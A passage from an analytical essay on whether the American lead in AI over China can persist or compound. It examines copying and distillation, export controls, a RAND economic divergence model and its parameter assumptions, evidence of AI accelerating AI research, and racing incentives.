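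Abiri's percentages are the weakest part of this case. A gap in percent doesn't convert into months, and Epoch's measurements show a lag that has persisted since 2023. A lead can persist even if rivals constantly copy the leader's advances, as long as the leader keeps producing new ones. The three essays give good reason to think that any particular American advance will reach China within a year, but less reason to think that China will catch up. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know both how quickly rivals can copy its advances and whether they will close the gap.

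### What copies badly

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a country can't reproduce them from stolen plans or captured examples alone. It also needs experienced engineers, specialised industries and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't fully write down.

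Arbel and Tokson accept that this happens, and give as examples stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. But they think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of researchers.

They seem right about trained models but only partly right about AI as a whole. Someone who steals the plans of a stealth aircraft still has to build it, while someone who steals a model's weights has the model. But to build the model's successor, the thief needs money, an organisation that can run very large training projects, and large numbers of advanced chips, which depend on the kind of manufacturing that has proved so hard to copy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas Microsoft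 spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Dotterrer largely agrees that the ability to use ideas is harder to copy than the ideas themselves. "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen", he writes. He adds that fitting a general model to a particular job depends on knowledge of one organisation and its problems, and that this knowledge doesn't spread the way algorithms do.

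None of this makes the lead in models permanent. Allen, who supports export controls, thought that even very strict ones could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead. On this view, the American lead in chips is entrenched, while its lead in models is brittle and has to be continually renewed.

### Whether a copier can take the lead

Some experts compare Chinese AI to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, according to the Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains more exactly how a laboratory with little compute can keep up. It can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first method can put it ahead, because the other two mainly bring it closer to what already exists. Even then, an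 invention must benefit the poorer laboratory more than its rivals, because the gap stays the same if both sides adopt it and gain equally.

Some Chinese executives have the same worry. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred the company's AI division from distilling outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase in which he reasoned that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. (The Information reported instead that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.) Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it could move from imitation to originality. The newsletter compares this with the Soviet chip industry, where engineers had orders to copy an American chip exactly and never caught up.

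The comparison is limited because DeepSeek and Moonshot are free to improve on what they copy, which Soviet engineers weren't. OpenAI built on Google's published architecture and then passed Google, so a follower that copies can take the lead if it has good ideas of its own and the resources to pursue them. Epoch AI similarly argues that catching up makes it easier to overtake the frontier later.

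Copying works against the leader while it is advancing, but rivals' reliance on copying may protect it somewhat if it slows down. A follower that relies mainly on distillation will close in on a leader that stops, but it will have less new material to learn from as it gets closer. A follower with its own research programme can keep improving. Chinese laboratories evidently use both distillation and their own research, but nobody has measured well how much they rely on each.

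### Signs that a lead is becoming more or less excludable

The time between a breakthrough and the first good copy is probably the most useful thing to watch. AI Under Heaven puts the usual delay at roughly four to six months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a good test, because the trend in July suggested that Chinese laboratories would not match it until March 2027, 11 months after its release. If they take at least that long, the frontier has become harder to copy, but if they match it sooner, the new safeguards have probably made little difference.

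Access to chips is another sign, though a single US government decision can change it. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which made the American lead harder to protect. In November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions, and the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Ahmed reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. If it can train a frontier model on them, export controls will protect much less of the lead.

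The tighter chip rules came within weeks of the new safeguards against distillation, so a wider gap in early 2027 would not show which had worked. Comparing laboratories would help. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent Chinese laboratories rely on distillation more than the big technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products. If so, the safeguards should hurt Moonshot more than ByteDance, while a shortage of chips would affect both. One of the essay's supporting points was that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling, but that no longer holds because Anthropic has since accused Alibaba.

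ByteDance is an especially useful test if it keeps to Zhang's ban. If its models stay as close to the frontier as models from laboratories that distil, then copying matters less than IFP thinks, and better safeguards would not add much to the American lead. If ByteDance falls behind those laboratories, the safeguards are worthwhile.

Security against theft is harder to judge from outside, since a successful thief has good reason to hide the theft. A laboratory's own assurance is weak evidence. It would be stronger if independent testers with a state's resources had tried to reach the weights and failed. Until that happens, a leader should assume that a determined government could take its best model, and not count on the full length of its lead when deciding how long to pause.

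## Testing whether a lead feeds on itself: a model of divergence

Sytsma's economic model, which RAND published in February 2026, puts the follower's copying and the leader's gains from being ahead into one set of equations. These show which must be larger for the gap to widen.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a gap that widens beyond the follower's power to close it. Having one depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. A 10 percent lead can qualify if it compounds, while a country five times as rich as its follower has no such advantage if its lead is shrinking. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce others.

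Sytsma is not quite consistent about how permanent such an advantage is. In the preface, Sytsma calls falling behind "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion accepts that regimes can shift and that rivals can in principle contest the advantage. The conclusion fits the model better, because a follower in the simulations can sometimes bring a widening gap under control.

### Two blocs and three gaps

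The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each produces a single all-purpose good with capital, human labour and AI that can fully replace that labour. Sytsma tracks the gap between them in technology quality (x), in how widely the economy uses AI (z), and in the hardware available to run it (h). Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

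With a prime for the rate of change per year, the equations are:

x′ = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
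| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as markets fill up and rivals imitate | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as rivals build their own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through running AI at scale | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
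| μ | How strongly an income lead feeds into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The first equation contains min(z, h) because a country learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. In the second, the term with τ is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and then it pulls deployment back.

The remaining variable, y, is the income gap. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware limits deployment. If capital moves slowly, part of the income gap appears years later. When hardware is plentiful, this delay cannot stop a gap in technology and deployment from widening.

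The head start lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps grow or shrink through feedback alone.

### How a gap comes to widen

The simplest route to divergence is self-reinforcing technology, where λx is above zero. A technology gap then raises its own growth rate, as it would under recursive self-improvement. Nothing else in the model can offset this, so every run with a positive λx diverges.

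The deployment flywheel can keep a lead growing even when copying steadily erodes the technology gap. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. The technology gap x grows only if learning from deployment (β·z) exceeds the loss to copying, so the deployment gap z must be large enough relative to x. The deployment gap grows only if the push from better technology (ρ·x) exceeds the losses to saturation and imitation, so z must also be small enough relative to x. Some ratio of z to x meets both requirements exactly when β·ρ > λx·λz, which means that each gap feeds the other faster than leakage drains them. Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive.

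When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in the technology equation. Better technology raises income, which buys hardware, and the leader learns more because it can run more AI. With fast-moving capital, this hardware-reinvestment loop widens the gap when β·μ > λx·(λh + μ). The μ on the right appears because extra hardware also raises income directly, which buys more hardware and offsets part of the natural decay in the hardware lead. With slow capital, the condition has more terms but follows the same logic.

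Sytsma illustrates these routes with invented values. In the flywheel case, all three λs are −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The gap grows because the reinforcing product, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exceeds the eroding one, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With unlimited hardware, the gap would double about once a year. But only a tenth of the income gap feeds into hardware (μ = 0.1), so hardware soon becomes the limit and the other test applies. The gap still grows, because β·μ = 0.09 exceeds λx·(λh + μ) = (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.02, but it takes about four and a half years to double.

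In the scaling-wall case, where progress runs into diminishing returns, all three λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of β and ρ is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 product of two λs, so the gap closes, halving within three to four years. The two gaps cannot both grow, because z would have to be both more than five times x and less than 0.4 times x.

In the stable-gap case, hardware is the binding constraint, with λs of −0.15, β of 0.2 and μ of 0.05. The reinforcing side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the eroding side is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The gap therefore closes, but the two sides are so nearly balanced that half of it remains after about 30 years. To a politician, the lead would look permanent. If the chip shortage ended, the flywheel test would apply, and with ρ at 0.4 the gap would widen instead of closing (0.08 against 0.0225).

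### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, split evenly between fast and slow capital and between the four lengths of head start. Each simulation used random values from the ranges in the table.

Depending on the group, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, and 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within the 20 years. The remaining runs diverged more slowly, with the leader on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower at the end. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because the mathematical definition requires only an unstable gap, but a follower in that position can still compete.

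To develop a hundredfold gap in 20 years, two economies that start level would need growth rates about 26 percentage points apart every year. Using an earlier growth model for RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If a country kept that advantage over a rival for 20 years, its economy would roughly double in size relative to the rival's.

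A longer head start widened the gap but hardly affected whether runs diverged. With fast capital, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share that converged stayed near 20 percent. This follows from the equations, in which the head start sets the size of the gap and whether it grows or shrinks depends on the feedback terms.

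Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the pure flywheel for two. According to Sytsma's summary of the work, the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some runs took only three years.

### Intervening at a fivefold gap

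Sytsma then tested what a follower could still do once the leader was five times as rich. The more aggressive policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips with limits on its supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, certification and procurement rules.

| | Hundredfold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap averted, other cases |
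|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the hundredfold gap by about 1.3 years on average. Had the follower acted as early as possible, denial would have prevented the gap in only about a quarter of these cases.

The 11.5 percent probably reflects Sytsma's choice of policy strength more than anything about AI. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λx. The positive values of λx run up to 0.50, so this pushes about 12 percent of them below zero and leaves the lead self-reinforcing in the rest. The same calculation gives 4 percent for weak denial, close to the simulated 3.0. A policy twice as strong would presumably avert about twice as many cases, and nobody knows how far real export controls would move λx. The 92.8 percent is also less precise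 than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that weak early action beats strong late action. That is reasonable advice when the technology is self-reinforcing. In the other cases, the strength of the action also matters a great deal, since at the same fivefold gap strong denial works three times as often as weak denial.

The test also models a policy set by the follower. With American chip controls, the leader is trying to hold back the follower, so these percentages don't estimate the effect of the current controls.

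### The trouble with the parameter ranges

The simulation shares depend on the range chosen for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5 percent of draws self-reinforcing. If those runs were certain to diverge, the chosen range guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

The shares are more informative when split by kind of technology. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those runs (roughly 78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (between 5 and 6 percent). Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI progress is self-reinforcing in this sense would get an overall share of about 13 percent, far below the published 39 to 62 percent.

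Sytsma didn't intend the ranges as a forecast either. The simulations are meant for "deep uncertainty", which *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014) defines as a situation where the parties do not know or agree on the right model, or on the prior probabilities of its inputs. Lempert, Popper and colleagues stress in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013) that RAND's method for such cases does not use models to describe a best-estimate future. The simulations can show which combinations of assumptions lead to divergence, but not how likely those combinations are.

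The top of the λx range comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argues that AI able to automate AI research could set off a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Sytsma starts from software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automation makes this four times as fast. Half of the extra progress counts towards technology quality, and a quarter of that stays with the leader after copying. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. The one-half share has some empirical support, but the one-quarter share is an assumption. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be 0.21, and about 41 percent of draws would be self-reinforcing.

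This calculation seems to have a deeper problem. It gives the speed at which a gap opens between a leader that has automated its research and a follower that hasn't. That speed is a constant push, like φ in the first equation, and it ends when the follower automates too. The λx term, by contrast, grows as the gap widens, so using the calculated speed as λ treats a temporary push as permanent compounding.

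The bottom of the range, −0.30, may understate how quickly followers copy technology. At that value, half of a technology gap closes in 2.3 years. Followers often reproduce a particular AI advance within about six months, and a gap that halved that quickly would have a λx of about −1.4. With that value in the flywheel example, the hardware test becomes 0.09 against 0.14, and the gap closes instead of growing. The comparison isn't exact, since x covers technology across a whole economy and a language model is easier to copy than a modernised factory. Still, the range excludes copying as fast as critics of the AI race describe.

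The ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis, as Sytsma acknowledges. They also favour divergence, because both parameters can reach 1 while λx·λz never exceeds 0.108 when copying erodes the technology gap. The flywheel condition therefore holds in about 86 percent of those draws. Pure flywheels are still rare in the results because hardware runs short first.

Finally, the model keeps every value fixed for 20 years. With λx at 0.5, a lead of 28 percent would grow into a ratio with more than a thousand digits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to the Forethought work, predicts more limited growth. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Sytsma notes that if catching up became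 easier as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap.

### Income, time and the rest of the world

The model measures income, which a large economy can take years to turn into military strength. Sytsma shows in an appendix that divergence remains possible if AI can't fully replace human labour, but a lead in deployment has a weaker effect on income while that labour still matters. The model also leaves out loss of control, since its AI systems always do what their operators intend. Many people who want a pause want it because of that risk, so the model can't be used to weigh the benefits of a pause.

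A leader's income gap can widen without giving it longer to pause. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Sytsma cites, describes growth that speeds up as output rises, because AI lets a country invest its output in creating more labour. In its illustration, each country's output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) from a different starting level Y₀. Rearranged, this is 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, so the smaller economy follows the larger one's path with a fixed delay, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, even though the ratio between the economies grows without limit.

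Sytsma's equations contain only gaps, not levels, so they can't show whether the follower is two months or ten years behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking the leader's and the follower's frontiers separately, with the speed of diffusion determining how long the follower takes to catch up. This makes its model more useful for deciding how long a country can pause.

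The model also simplifies the world into two blocs, which affects who can pull away. Forethought points out that the United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it if they traded with each other. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States and its allies already have that much, and Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly give the United States more than half on its own.

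Even then, the leader would have to keep its technology at home while its own companies competed to sell it. Forethought imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories, which would then build the new robots. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop technology spreading. λx in the RAND model would therefore depend partly on policy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks and spying to dwindle anyway once AI replaced human researchers. If so, λx could rise at the same time as the stakes.

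The feedback might depend on exchange between the leader and its rival. In one scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), neither bloc can sustain an explosion alone, because each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement inside the bloc. When advances pass between the blocs, the figure for the whole network rises to about 1.15, and progress feeds on itself. The values are illustrative, not estimates of how the United States and China compare. But if AI progress works like this, a leader that cut off exchange with its rival to entrench its lead would also stop the process that was supposed to make the lead grow.

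## Evidence on whether AI leads are compounding now

In Sytsma's simulations, a gap rarely kept widening unless better AI sped up AI research. Anthropic began publishing figures on this effect in 2026 and let outsiders examine its internal data. AI does seem to be speeding up research at this one leading laboratory. It is less clear that this lengthens anyone's lead, because if every laboratory benefits from the same feedback, they all speed up.

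### AI systems doing AI research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the AI's role on a six-level scale designed by Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but did no work fully autonomously.

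The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic has already hit this kind of limit with code. Claude now writes most of it, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude also rates its own contribution, which is awkward. Still, the index is probably an improvement on the evidence Anthropic had in February, when its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

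In November, METR published a more direct measurement, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible.

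METR gave many caveats, including that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR's staff disagreed with one another, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its September system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). Both findings could be right if the doubling is recent or confined to gradeable tasks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's estimate seems to deserve more weight than the system card because it is newer and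 comes from outside the company.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain or the start of a runaway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates the two. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires

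return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one percent change in another. The paper estimates the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It estimates the last at 6.5, meaning that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

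The best available estimate is that each additional point of model capability raises productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they expect the effect per point to keep rising.

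This conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the same 9 percent exceeds. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. So "probably not yet" is a fair summary, but the margin may be small.

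METR's doubling doesn't contradict this. With the fourfold estimate, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. An initial 1 percent of progress then leads to another 0.56 percent, which leads to another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the pace of progress if these gains had time to accumulate.

The speedup could also run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process until it needs no compute, efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI might speed up "narrow" capabilities such as coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, well before it speeds up the broader ones most of the economy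 needs. METR's result fits that pattern, since it covers tasks that are easy to grade.

### How much speed extra compute buys

If AI systems do more of the research, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory's compute advantage of about 3.5 to 1 over a Chinese counterpart may let it do research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so adding researchers doesn't speed up the work proportionally.

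These two numbers imply a simple rule. If speed grows as compute raised to some power α, then α = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so research speed goes up roughly with the square root of compute. Other values of α give quite different advantages:

| α | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | With 9 times | With 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (research parallelises badly) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 (close to Parrack's estimate) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
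| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 1.0 (perfectly) | 3.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |

The right value of α may depend on what limits research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute, not research labour, is the main bottleneck. In that case extra chips are worth more, and α could be closer to 1. But the same assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, the most feared way for a lead to compound, because adding AI researchers would not relieve the shortage of chips.

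A constant compute advantage doesn't make a lead compound either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. If both laboratories' compute grows at that rate and the leader has 3.5 times as much, the follower will reach the leader's present amount in about a year, and will still be about a year behind in compute five years later. The lead in time grows only if the ratio rises or the leader's better AI gets more out of each chip. Parrack's figure doesn't measure any gain from better AI, since it assumes equal capability on both sides.

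### Revenue and data

Spending is the most obvious way for the ratio to rise. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation that is not a very strong source, reports that Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. It gives growth rates of roughly 76 percent for the American companies and above 80 percent for the Chinese ones. At those rates, the gap in dollars would grow by about 75 percent after another year, but the ratio would slip to about 7.3 because the two sides would be growing at nearly the same rate.

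Much of this money doesn't come from AI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, points out that established technology companies are spending advertising and other revenue on data centres. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment. AI revenue therefore affects spending on compute mostly through investors' expectations, which could change quickly.

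The loop could become stronger, which would favour American companies. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But adding compute takes longer at larger scales, a problem that leaders reach before smaller followers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build and having the compute. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

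Limited electricity could also slow American reinvestment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in computing clusters fragile, partly because grid capacity is limited and permits are hard to get. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan's Brookings testimony to Congress.

There is even less evidence about data from deployment. In principle, a widely used model gives its developer more examples of what users want and where the model fails, which help train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their equations but found hardly any figures on what laboratories spend on data, let alone how much of it comes from users. By 80,000 Hours' count, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, so OpenAI should benefit more if the loop matters. Chinese open models lead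 in downloads, but this is less of an advantage for collecting data than it looks, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending any data back to the developer.

### What keeps the followers close

If being ahead strongly helped a laboratory stay ahead, the lead would rarely change. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader among American laboratories between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Some of these probably reflect release dates more than research, since a laboratory can take first place by releasing a model while its rivals are still testing theirs. Even so, such frequent changes are hard to reconcile with any one laboratory having had a strongly compounding advantage over its rivals during that period.

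Rankings by human voters are similarly close. In March 2026, 22 points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With that gap, the top model wins about 53 percent of votes against the fourth. Such rankings hide differences on hard tasks, though. The same report also shows that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

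The gap between the United States and China has mostly held steady at around seven months, and the widening to nine is still only a projection. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, though commentators keep describing China as catching up. A roughly constant compute ratio would produce a steady lag, and copying would shorten it. A steady lag doesn't show that China is about to catch up or that the United States is pulling away.

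### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The evidence suggests that this both entrenches the American lead in compute and pushes China to build its own chip industry sooner, though over different periods.

China's chip factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chan explains that they instead make repeated passes with older equipment, which produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each working one. The AI Futures Project forecasts in *Why America Wins* that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which the project considers the crucial years. In an older projection, the think tank CNAS estimated that if trends at the time continued, the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, partly because of better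 hardware. A country cut off from new hardware would miss that part of the savings and fall further behind each year the export controls held. But CNAS also expected capabilities to spread rapidly because training would become so much cheaper overall.

Chan points to the Chinese market as evidence of the opposite effect. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of AI chip sales there before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent in 2025. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000. SMIC and other manufacturers hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Chan concludes that the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

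The market share is weaker evidence than it seems, because domestic firms' share rises when a government keeps the main foreign supplier out, even if they make no more chips than before. The production figures are mostly targets, and China had already set out in 2014 to lead the industry by 2030, so it would have built much of this capacity without the controls. The lead depends on total Chinese computing power relative to American, which remains low. The controls therefore probably make the American lead more durable for the next couple of years, though Anthropic warns that China could catch up by 2028 if Washington leaves the loopholes open. Their effect on the lead in the 2030s is much harder to predict.

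### Telling a shared feedback from one that widens the gap

If AI helps two laboratories' research equally, the gap between them stays the same, as with the shared tricks that Epoch AI describes. Anthropic and OpenAI both use coding agents heavily and sell them to others. Chinese laboratories are closest to the frontier in coding agents, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. For now, most of the benefit to research seems to be shared, though followers get it later.

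That delay can make a shared feedback look like divergence. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 points a year and the follower is seven months behind, a gap of about 8 points. The leader then doubles its pace, and the follower does the same seven months later. The gap in scores is now about 16 points, which looks like a compounding lead, but the follower is still seven months behind. A private feedback would also lengthen the lag in months, and would keep doing so over several generations of models without any rise in the compute ratio. This would not show up in public rankings if the leader kept its best research models to itself.

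The clearest sign of a compounding lead among American laboratories would be that first place stopped changing hands. If one laboratory stayed first for a year while rivals with similar compute fell further behind at each release, it would probably have an advantage they couldn't get. METR could test this more directly by repeating its Anthropic study at other laboratories. If OpenAI and Google have also doubled their pace, they are benefiting from the same feedback, but if only the leader has, that would be the best evidence yet that its lead is compounding.

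There is a small hint that part of the speed-up is private. McCandlish said that Anthropic had redacted what was driving it partly because publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals don't know all of it yet. Rivals have worked out most earlier advances within a few months, and whether they do so again would be strong evidence of how durable this kind of lead is.

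## How the prospect of falling behind for good drives racing

Nobody has shown that a lead in AI is compounding today. But a government that expects leads to start compounding in a few years has a reason to race now, because it does not want to be second when that happens.

In *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch contrast the AI race with the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither country could gain a lead that the other couldn't reverse. If Britain built one dreadnought, Germany could build two. With self-improving AI, building more might not help the follower catch up. The leader's systems would be designing their own successors, so the gap would keep growing while the follower worked to close it, and the leader could also buy more chips.

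Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of US–China business, says a belief of this kind is common in Washington. The belief, as he describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, is that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work, would then set off recursive self-improvement.

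An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes an extreme version of this argument, in which the winner would have a near-permanent monopoly on AGI and this would be fatal for the loser. Washington and Beijing might both know the technology was unsafe, but they would continue because each was more afraid of the other getting it first. The analysis calls this the "suicide region".

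The reasoning is that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. This explains why both sides might take more risk than is good for them, but it doesn't support the analysis's conclusion that ignoring the risk is rational. A government that stops racing removes only the danger that its own programme adds, so whether to stop depends on how likely the rival is to carry on and how safely it would do so.

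### What has to be true

The argument needs several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

| Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| At some threshold, probably when AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up sharply | No particular year is decisive, so the leader has more freedom to choose when to stop |
| Nobody can catch the first to cross the threshold | Coming second is expensive but temporary |
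| The rival is close behind | The leader can pause for a while and still cross first |
| The rival is trying to reach the same threshold | The leader has much less reason to hurry |

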